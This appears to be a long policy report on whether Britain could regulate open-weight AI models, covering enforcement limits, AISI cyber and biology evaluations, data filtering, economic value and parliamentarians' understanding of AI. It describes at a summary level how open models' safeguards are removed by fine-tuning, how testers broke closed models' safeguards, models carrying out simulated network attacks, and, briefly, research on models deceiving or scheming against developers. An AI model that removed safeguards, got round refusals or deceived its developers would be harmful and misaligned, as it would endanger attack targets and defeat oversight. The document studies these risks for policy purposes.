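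A duty to test products sold in Britain would be much easier to enforce. Before selling to the hospital, the Bristol company would have to show, for instance, that its product does not mark urgent cases as routine. Medical device rules may already require something similar. These tests would protect patients but reveal little about what a criminal could do with the original model. The ten-person company would also have to pay for them, while the laboratory that had the money to train the model would not.

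Hugging Face would be easier to influence than the laboratory, because it is a well-known company that wants to stay on good terms with governments. It could label the model, block downloads from British addresses or remove the file. But Britain would again be regulating a foreign company. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, noted that Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code, are "US-anchored infrastructure" that European companies, public agencies and researchers already depend on.

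A British user could get round a block with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, or find the model on another site. If the duty were expensive enough, Hugging Face might stop serving Britain, which would also cut off hundreds of thousands of harmless models. A hosting duty would bring back the problem that Reynolds described, because a website can withdraw its service even though the developer of an open model cannot easily withdraw the model.

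NC12, a proposed clause that was not added to the cyber bill, would have let ministers order an emergency shutdown. They would use such an order only after something had gone badly wrong. They could stop the hospital's product if it ran in a British data centre, and staff would then have to sort referrals by hand until someone fixed it. The order would not affect a copy of the model that the criminal was running on a machine at home.

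The supplier rule in the government's amendment to the cyber bill fits the Bristol company well, because the company has a contract with a hospital. Regulators could presumably inspect it and require it to report incidents. Smith reads the amendment as also allowing them to designate the Chinese laboratory as a critical supplier, but they would then have to enforce duties against a company with no presence in Britain.

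All five measures would affect the Bristol company or its customer more than the criminal. Only the release threshold and a testing duty on the laboratory could keep the model from becoming public. Britain alone could not enforce either against a laboratory that did not comply.

### What partial control could achieve

Supporters of limits can accept nearly all of this and still want a law, because many of the possible harms don't involve criminals. If the Bristol company's product misjudges urgent cases, patients suffer even though everyone involved is honest and easy to find. Rules on products and suppliers would help those patients whatever a fraudster does with the same model. This is a good argument for regulating the use of open models, but it does not support limits on publishing them.

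The argument for limiting publication depends on making dangerous models harder to obtain. A government that wants to attack British power stations will get a capable model whatever Parliament decides, but a teenager who wants to cause trouble might give up if the obvious website does not have one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore considers different kinds of users separately. It concludes that R1's effect on welfare depended on who gained usable capability and what they did with it.

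Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even if each took half a byte, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most criminals would have to rent powerful servers to run it at a useful speed, and cloud companies can check who their customers are. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The American government can therefore intervene through cloud companies much more easily than Britain can. Such controls would not affect small models that people can run on their own computers, and these models keep getting better.

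Even a short delay could help defenders. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a few months without a public version would give hospitals and banks time to use closed models to find and fix those flaws first. But AI is advancing quickly. CEPS reported that the success rate of AI agents on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years, and warned that restraint by closed developers "only holds until Open Source (OS) catches up". Britain could not impose even a short delay on a developer in China by itself.

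Another option is to make open models safer to publish. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls for investment in tamper-resistant models and in methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Britain could fund some of this research without passing a law, and foreign developers might adopt a method that worked if it was cheap, though they would have less reason to if it made their models worse. Nobody has yet shown that such protections can withstand a determined user who has the weights.

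Parliament banned models made to generate child abuse images although offenders can still find them abroad, and defenders of limits could cite that ban in support. But it places almost no burden on honest businesses, so it is worth having even if it stops only a few offenders. A limit on general-purpose models would have to prevent considerably more harm to be worth having.

### The Manchester Compact

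Andy Burnham's answer is the Manchester Compact, an agreement he wants to negotiate with other countries during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where nearly all the relevant developers are based. But it usually works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding.

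None of those aims is specifically about publishing weights, and they would apply unevenly to open models. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that the Compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems. The hospital could intervene in its own copy of a model, but the laboratory could not. The hospital could also report incidents, while the criminal would not. Independent checks would help most, provided they took place before publication and somebody acted on a bad result, but the aims published so far don't settle either point.

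Burnham seems to have had a different danger in mind. Byrne's transcript shows that he read MPs a letter from AISI, which raised the possibility that AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. That could happen inside a laboratory that never publishes anything. Narayan had linked open models to the G20 in October but had not proposed limiting them.

On 5 December, MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She asked developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to let independent testers examine their models before release, and called for hotlines with China for AI emergencies. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), her recommendations also covered open-weight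 models.

Metreweli is an intelligence chief and does not make policy. She asked for testing to become normal practice, whereas Reynolds rejected a legal duty, so a minister could agree with both. But developers could refuse the tests she proposed or ignore the results, as they can with AISI's existing tests. AISI may also lack the capacity for this work. Metreweli contrasted its funding of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

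Any agreement on open weights would need to include China. The strongest American models are already closed, while many of the best open ones are Chinese, so a deal among Western countries would mostly bind companies that would not have published their best models anyway. A single capable developer outside the agreement could make a dangerous model available to everyone. A partial agreement is more useful for closed models, because each company that joins at least controls its own system.

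Smaller groups of countries could still do preparatory work. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and planned to publish advice that July on testing models. Shared tests would make it easier for countries to agree on a capability threshold. A group of rich countries would also be a larger market than Britain alone, which might persuade a developer like Meta to accept conditions. It would have less influence over a Chinese developer with few customers there.

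American policy is a discouraging precedent for restricting open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote export controls for the weights of certain closed models but exempted models whose weights were public, as *The open-weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. The administration made this exemption even though many of the leading developers were based in the United States and it wanted to keep advanced AI from the country's rivals. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later.

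Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants to keep the option of introducing protections before the negotiations finish. He has not said whether those might include a limit on open release, and Reynolds's interview suggests that at least one senior minister would object to a testing law.

### What would settle the dispute

The argument about lost access may soon be the easiest to test. The EU was due to gain powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, just after GovAI's data ended. If researchers extended the data through 2027 and found that developers were holding back more models in the EU but not in Britain, Reynolds's fear would look well founded. If the gap between the EU and Britain stayed the same or shrank, he would need a better reason to reject a testing duty. The researchers would have to count open-weight releases separately and include Chinese developers,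 because the present figures contain almost no information about either.

Knowing how long a restriction delays access would also help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when people can use it online, when the weights become available, and when a given kind of user can run it. With enough records, researchers could estimate how soon an equally good open model appears after one developer withholds a model. A two-week delay would hardly justify a law, but a year's delay might if hospitals and other likely targets used the time to improve their defences.

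The hardest thing to find out is who misuses open models. If most offenders are casual users who take whatever is on Hugging Face, a hosting duty could prevent a lot of harm despite its gaps. If most are skilled criminals or foreign states, the duty would mainly inconvenience companies like the one in Bristol. Police could start by recording which models they find on seized computers and where the suspects got them. Incident reports from hospitals and energy companies would also help, although victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

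## Evidence on the dangers and economic benefits of open models

Even if Britain could enforce a limit on open-weight models, the limit would be worth having only if it prevented more harm than it caused. Researchers have measured the dangerous abilities of these models in some detail, and AISI has done much of that work. The evidence on what open models are worth to British businesses is much weaker.

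Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarised research on the dangers in the *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from more than 100 experts and help from AISI staff. They confirmed that an open model's safeguards are easy to remove and that nobody can undo a release, though they thought taking a model off a hosting site would still deter many casual misusers. They also warned that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

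### How far open models lag behind

A shorter gap between the release of the best closed models and similar open-weight ones gives defenders less time to prepare before criminals get a model without safeguards, but it also gives start-ups access to something closer to the best technology.

"Less than a year" was a cautious estimate. Bengio and colleagues relied on data from the research group Epoch AI, whose own estimate in October 2025 was about three months, according to its summary page *Open-weight models*.

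Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made one of the newest estimates. For each major open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a combined index of tests, and counted the days between the two. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open model. On this measure, the gap grows by a day each day and shrinks suddenly when a strong open model appears.

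The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. By this measure, a British firm that avoided Chinese models would be using technology about six months behind instead of three.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind when the problems were private, but only 4 to 6 months behind when they were public. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found a gap of four months on widely used tests and up to eight months on a measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI suggested that trailing developers might be tuning their models to the popular tests, or that open models might struggle more with long tasks. Raschka's figure of three months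 may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in practical use. It also leaves out closed models that companies have built but not released.

AISI published its own measurement of the gap in cyber security in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Published | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
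| December 2025 | AISI | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 93 days |

The two cyber estimates came from different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. Epoch AI likened the four-month gap of May 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

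### AISI's cyber tests

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, that were candidates for the most capable in cyber security. It gave them 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months earlier, but the comparison is less certain at the hardest level because it had only eight tasks.

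The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had few such networks to test on. The networks also had no staff defending them, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run bank.

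AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. But GLM-5.2 matched closed models that came out before April 2026. That month, two new closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

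Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly answered this question by testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. They gave the model 41 recent flaws in browser software and measured how far it could get towards exploiting each one (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

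On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

These comparisons probably make Kimi K3 look less useful to criminals than it is. The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to see what the models could do, but a criminal who signs up for a closed model gets it with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

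In October, researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could use public security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender may therefore have much less than six months to deal with a particular flaw, even if open models stay six months behind.

All these experiments measured what models can do in tests, not how often people use them to cause harm. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. Producing child abuse images, the harm most clearly linked to open models, does not depend on frontier models.

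### Biology and safeguards that resist tampering

AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other dangers, and there is less evidence on open models in biology. In a study that AISI described in December 2025, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory procedure in virology. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one compared with those who had only the internet, though a workable written procedure is still far from a weapon. The study was about frontier models in general, but if open models are only four to eight months behind, the best of them may well now be as useful as those in the study.

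SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how often 52 models from ten developers refused dangerous biological requests. The most cautious refused almost all of them, but every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Because users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, improving its refusals would help mostly against people who do not bother to alter it.

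A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. Anyone who later fine-tuned the model to be harmful would have to teach it the subject, not just stop it refusing. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that the filtering was more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added after training. Stephen Casper of AISI said it could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI" (University of Oxford, 2025).

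The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. AISI reported no significant loss of performance, but Bengio and colleagues cautioned that filtering might also affect useful abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was also effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but that its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Filtering would probably be less useful against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skills.

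In their 2025 guide, AISI's researchers judged filtering and full-access audits to be two of the most important ways to manage the risks. In such an audit, examiners get the weights before release and fine-tune the model to see how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on the open models it released in August 2025, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

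The guide also lists keeping the weights of high-risk systems closed as an option. But it calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", and it does not recommend a law. AISI's published advice is therefore compatible with both voluntary restraint by developers and a legal threshold.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and other technology. If a new open model is no more useful to a fraudster than last year's, publishing it adds almost nothing to the risk of fraud, even if the total amount of fraud is alarming.

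Whether Kimi K3 added a new capability depends on what counts as already available. Critics of open release can point to its advance over GLM-5.2, since it got six steps further through the simulated attack on average. Defenders can point out that two closed models had already completed the same attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, so Kimi K3 did nothing that AI could not do before.

A better comparison would look at what a criminal can get from a closed model. AISI's testers eventually broke every system's safeguards, but some took much more work than others. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get answers to dangerous biological requests from one leading model, and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI expected a novice to take far longer. Publishing an equally capable open model would therefore give little extra help to a skilled attacker, who can get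 round a closed model's safeguards anyway, but could help a novice a lot. It would help both less if another closed model were just as capable and badly protected.

Bengio and colleagues also warned that small increases in risk add up. Suppose that each new open model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a certain attack by two percentage points. A regulator that compared each model only with the previous one might approve ten in a row and allow a total rise of 20 points. It could instead compare every model with a fixed starting point, but the tenth developer would reasonably complain of being blamed for risk that the other nine had added.

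The same reasoning applies to benefits. A new open model's value to a start-up is how much more useful it is than the models the start-up can already download. A limit on future releases would not remove those existing models.

### What open models are worth to British businesses

Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that few studies had measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they looked at research on related subjects. One study projected that open source software would contribute about 2.2 per cent of national GDP worldwide in the long run. Another estimated that open science was worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU.

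OpenUK has figures for Britain, but they are also about software. ITPro's *UK open source ecosystem can bridge growing tech industry skills gap* reports OpenUK's finding that people in Britain who work on open source software contributed 27 per cent of the value that the country's technology sector added to the economy in 2022. OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* counted 38,325 British developers who had contributed to open source projects at least once, 7 per cent more than a year earlier. OpenUK is an industry body that promotes open technology, so the annual survey it uses to collect data for its estimates of economic value may attract people who already favour open technology.

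A limit on model weights would affect almost none of this activity. Someone who writes open source payroll software does not need to publish a language model, so the 27 per cent is not the share of the sector at risk. Neither these figures nor the Lords committee's count of British AI companies measures how many start-ups build on open models.

The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open source projects, found in a report made with Meta that 76 per cent of Indian start-ups used open source AI. Meta benefits from such findings. Even if the figure were the same in Britain, it would show only that start-ups use these models, not that a restriction would slow their growth. Suppose 76 of every 100 British start-ups use open models, but 60 of these need only a small model and another 10 could switch to a closed one at little cost. A limit on the most capable open models would then seriously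 affect only six. It would affect far more if most start-ups needed the strongest open model to compete. The Indian survey does not distinguish between these two cases.

The evidence on prices is better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but AISI, which does not, found even larger differences. On cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and a company that runs an open model on its own machines would pay different amounts.

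A lower price per task may make little difference to a business's total costs. If a start-up spends £1 million a year, including £50,000 on a closed model, an open model at 60 per cent of the price would save it £20,000, or 2 per cent of its costs. The saving would matter far more to a company whose product makes millions of requests a day. Some firms may care more about control than price, especially after the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June.

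The public sector's gains from open models are also hard to measure. If Dame Chi Onwurah was right in March 2026 that the public sector had deployed only proprietary models, most of the benefits were still to come. The government's hackathon and its funding for Oxford and University College London show that officials expect open source AI to be useful, but not how much money it has saved or whether those savings required the most capable models.

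Researchers could learn more from cases in which companies lost access to a model. They could compare European start-ups that Meta excluded from one of its Llama models in 2024 with similar companies elsewhere that could use it. They could also ask British firms what they did when Anthropic withdrew its models. If many moved to an open model within a few days and lost no customers, that would be good evidence that open models are valuable as a backup.

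### Which limits would affect start-ups

Some restrictions would affect British start-ups much more than others would. A capability threshold near the frontier would directly restrict only a few developers, and the two leaders in Raschka's comparison, Moonshot and Amazon, are foreign.

The indirect loss to start-ups that wanted a withheld model might be modest at first. On Raschka's index, the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 337 and 323, and the best closed model scored 368. A threshold between the two open models would leave start-ups with Ergo, which scored 14 points lower. Many products would work about as well, but a company that sells a coding agent might lose customers to a rival that uses the best closed model.

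A fixed threshold would affect more companies over time, perhaps quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. A limit that applied only to very large models when ministers introduced it might therefore apply to a model on an office computer about a year later.

Requirements to filter training data and allow full-access audits would also fall on the original developers. Filtering out data about dangerous viruses would hardly affect most start-ups, although it might affect one that designs vaccines. The developer would have to spend time and money on the audits, but nobody would lose access to safe models.

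Rules for everyone who downloads, fine-tunes or republishes a model would affect the most start-ups, because nearly all companies that build on open models do at least one of these. AISI's cyber results do not support rules this broad, because they cover only a few of the most capable models, and AISI found large differences even between those.

The evidence therefore supports testing the most capable open models more strongly than it supports restricting open models in general. It is less clear whether the evidence justifies banning the publication of a model that fails the tests, because nobody has measured how many attacks such a ban would prevent or how much British firms would lose. The case for a ban would be strongest if examiners found that a model could help novices cause mass casualties, that no equally capable model was already available, and that filtering could not fix the problem.

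### What ministers have used

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* said that AISI's December 2025 findings would inform policy decisions. Narayan seems to have used them almost immediately. His answer to an MP that month included the phrase "decentralises control", which also appears in AISI's report with much the same argument.

He was less specific two months later in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, where he wrote about public trust, growth and security but did not mention open models, although the report has a section on them. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who also wrote a foreword, called for "responsible openness". Forewords are short and ceremonial, so they are weak evidence of what either minister thought important.

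Narayan's written statement to Parliament in October 2026 did not mention open models either, and so did not cite AISI's July results. But those results support his programme to find and fix flaws in government software, because AISI had concluded that defenders had only a short time before the most advanced cyber abilities of the time might become available without the same safeguards.

Ministers have offered less evidence for the economic benefits. Feryal Clark gave no figures in her February 2025 answer, though she may have had no good British estimate to cite.

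None of Jonathan Reynolds's reported remarks against compulsory testing in December 2026 dealt with open-weight models. By then, AISI had shown that it could test an open-weight model without a law making testing compulsory, once customers could use the model online, and that Kimi K3 could carry out a complete simulated attack. The remarks don't prove that Reynolds ignored these findings, because officials could have briefed him privately.

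## How well policymakers understand the technology and who informs them

AISI's results can shape policy only if politicians understand them or trust somebody who does. A minister can ask officials to explain a test, but most MPs and peers have no such help. Evidence of what they know about AI comes mainly from one old survey, a campaign group's reports and the questions they ask in public. The evidence of who tries to inform them is much better.

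### Surveys of MPs

The main survey is Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy, commissioned YouGov to question 108 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023, with a sample meant to represent the Commons. Of these MPs, 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society.

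The 23 per cent figure measures confidence, which is a poor guide to knowledge. An MP who had barely used ChatGPT could have said yes, and an expert in machine learning could have said no on the grounds that nobody could foresee the implications. An MP could also have thought hard about AI and jobs without knowing what a model's weights are. Because there were so few respondents, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

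The same survey found that only 6 per cent of MPs believed existing regulators had the skills and expertise to regulate AI. Carter reported in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 69 per cent lacked confidence in the regulators, and that Conservative and Labour MPs were about equally doubtful. The result was awkward for the government, whose white paper had given those regulators the job two months earlier.

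When asked about priorities for the roll-out of AI, 60 per cent of the MPs chose safety and 14 per cent chose innovation and growth. None of the published results concern open models, so these answers don't establish that MPs support restricting them. MPs who wanted a careful roll-out may have been thinking of facial recognition or credit scores. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 29 per cent were unsure whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

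Appraise had some stake in these findings, since its members make their living from the policy debate that its founders wanted to expand. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reported that one founder also complained of "scaremongering" about AI. But YouGov ran the survey, so serious distortion is unlikely.

Its age is a bigger problem, because the 2024 election brought in 335 new MPs, more than half the Commons, according to Thomas, in *Understanding Members of Parliament*. No newer survey seems to have asked MPs how well they understand AI. In YouGov's *Civic Future MP polling* (2025), which surveyed 108 MPs that January, 55 per cent thought newly elected members got too little training. When asked what training new MPs would value most, 76 per cent chose running an office and handling constituents' cases, from a list that did not include technology.

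Hale reported in *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'* that research by the consultancy Teneo found many British technology workers sceptical about politicians' understanding of AI. This is evidence of how those workers see politicians rather than of how much politicians know about AI.

Many MPs now use AI. In a report on MPs' use of AI tools, PoliticsHome said that members of both Houses used the stock phrase "I rise to speak" 601 times in about the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 times in the same period of 2023. Luke Evans, a Conservative MP who gave Parliament's first AI-written speech in 2022, was helping to trial Microsoft's Copilot. But using a chatbot teaches MPs little about open weights, because ChatGPT and Copilot run on remote servers and their users never handle a model file or see how easily somebody could alter one.

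### What ControlAI's briefings found

If its latest figures are right, ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has met far more parliamentarians than the 2023 survey questioned. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

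She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some peers had none, so most offices had nobody with time to read a technical report. Parliamentarians told her they were glad of the chance to ask "silly questions".

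The estimate is an impression from conversations, and it comes from an organisation whose work depends on politicians needing to be briefed. The sample is also unusual. García Martínez first looked for people interested in AI, then found that writing to parliamentarians she didn't know worked better than she had expected. Those who accepted a 45-minute briefing were probably more curious than those who ignored her emails, so Parliament as a whole may know even less than she thought. But members who already understood AI well had less reason to accept an introduction to it, and their absence would make Parliament seem less informed than it is.

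Her examples of mistakes are more useful than the percentage. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system. Others thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developer.

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive people. That gap matters for open models too, because a model's safeguards come from training and more training can remove them. Someone who imagines programmers writing a model's behaviour line by line might instead expect a developer to be able to lock the safeguards in place before publishing it.

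The briefings were not designed to explain open-weight models. García Martínez advises campaigners to avoid technical detail and to replace jargon such as "jailbreaking" and "frontier systems" with plain explanations. Her main talking points, which do not include open weights, are warnings from well-known scientists, opinion polls, safety standards in other industries and experiments on deceptive models. A policymaker could learn a lot about superintelligence from such a meeting without learning anything about downloadable models.

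#### How many signed

ControlAI asked the people it briefed to support a statement that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". One in three of the first group agreed. By February 2026, ControlAI had held 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them attended only by staff, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. MPs made up 42 per cent of this larger sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the devolved legislatures 22 per cent.

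The fullest outside assessment of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, co-written by lgonza. It isn't independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The authors disclose these ties.

By 5 May 2026, lgonza and the co-author count 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat in Westminster. They put the success rate at 48.5 per cent, leaving out anyone who supported the campaign before a meeting. The rise from one in three could mean that ControlAI had become better at explaining the problem. Another reason, according to García Martínez, is that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, existing supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. A busy MP can reasonably go by a trusted colleague's signature, but can do so without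 understanding the subject.

lgonza's post also compares the campaign with eight others, such as the People's Pledge, which won the support of 87 MPs for a referendum on EU membership in about a year. It concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly for its size. This is plausible, but the comparison measures only how many people signed and how fast. It offers no evidence of what the signatories understood, and the statement they signed does not mention open-weight models.

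### The Lords session of September 2023

Committee transcripts are better evidence because they contain politicians' own words. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the first hearing of the inquiry that led to the 2024 Lords report. On 12 September 2023, nine peers questioned Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI; Ben Brooks of Stability AI; Neil Lawrence of Cambridge; and Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute.

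Open models came up in the tenth of eleven questions, when Baroness Featherstone, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether power would lie with big technology companies or with "open-source AI". She said she was "terrified by the motivation of big tech", which "can be regulated but is probably toxic because its motive is profit", while open source "has all these toxic actors and cannot be regulated very easily". She added that she did not know and was relying on the witnesses.

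She correctly saw that openness and control are in tension, but she mistakenly treated open models as the alternative to big technology companies. Meta, one of the largest, had released Llama 2 that July. Hogarth pointed out that companies often open one layer of a technology to undermine a competitor in another, and said this was "not altruistic." He gave the example of Google, which opened its phone software, Android, to catch up with Apple.

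Neither the peers nor the witnesses used the word "weights", but the witnesses described some of the distinctions in other terms. Brooks explained that a model was only one component of a chatbot. With an open model, he said, one organisation might train it, a second fine-tune it and a third build the product, so nobody was sure who should deal with which risk. Hogarth asked whether the government should send sensitive taxpayer data to a company's online service or run a system it controlled, which is a question about access to a model rather than its publication.

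After Brooks said that developers and others could put safeguards in place, Featherstone asked what government's role should be. He divided the risks by type. Regulators could set standards for unreliable products, such as a chatbot that gives bad financial advice. Developers of the largest models might have to go through an evaluation for dangerous abilities before they could "perhaps" release them. Deliberate misuse was harder, and he thought it needed precautions by the developer, the company running the application and the websites that spread the results. Accepting that an evaluation might be required was a significant concession from a company that published open models, because a model that failed might not be released.

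Lord Kamall, a Conservative, then said the choice was "not black and white between closed and open". He declared that he advised the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for start-ups. But he went on to ask about open and proprietary data, and whether respecting copyright would leave developers with too little to train on. These questions were about the data developers may use, while the dispute over open weights is about whether they may publish their models' weights. Baroness Stowell, the chair, soon had to end the discussion because a minister was speaking in the chamber.

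Finally, she asked whether Britain would ever have its own large language model. Hogarth said the government would have to weigh spending perhaps $100 million on training a leading model against fine-tuning an older open one. So the peers heard that open models could be useful to the state as well as to start-ups.

The hearing was meant to introduce the subject, so broad questions were reasonable. The committee's report, which included a request for a review of publishing weights, was much more specific. The peers had evidently learned a good deal as a group, or had at least agreed to a text written by staff and advisers who had. The report does not show how much any one member understood.

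### What politicians mean by "open"

British politicians have since used "open" to mean several different things.

| Speaker or text | Words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Spencer's question about the Foreign Office | Open-weight models from Chinese developers | Models with published weights |
| Kanishka Narayan, March 2026 | "open-source, open-weight models" | Probably models with published weights |
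| Lord Tarassenko, January 2026 | "open up their models for safety testing" | Access for examiners |
| Lord Hunt, January 2026 | "open-source tools" | Software for everyday tasks |
| Dame Chi Onwurah's letter, March 2026 | "Open Source" | Mostly open standards |
| Clause NC16, June 2026 | Open source software | Software that meets the strict definition |

Each of these uses is understandable in context. They cause confusion when somebody counts them together, or when a minister promises to support "open source" and a developer takes this as a promise about model weights.

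Vocabulary is also an imperfect sign of understanding. In December 2025, Narayan spoke loosely of "open-sourcing" a model but correctly explained that users could then remove its safeguards. Spencer's wording was exact, but a researcher may have written it for him.

Parliamentarians asked one of the most precise questions at a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence on 26 January 2026. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers with none of a select committee's powers. According to CMS's *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), members asked about giving people access to training data "in addition to making models open source". They evidently knew that a developer can publish a model and keep its data private.

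OpenUK, the industry body for open technology, had complained about such confusion in 2023. Its *written evidence (LLM0115)* to the Lords committee said that a model's weights, code, documentation and training data could each be open or closed, and that regulators had "generally failed to grasp this nuance". It said that regulators divide products into open and closed, while software specialists divide them into open source and proprietary. Anyone could download Llama 2, but its licence restricted some commercial uses, so OpenUK called it proprietary. Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, had a licence that met the strict definition of open source. OpenUK compared a single law for every model labelled "open source" to regulating lorries, cars and bicycles identically.

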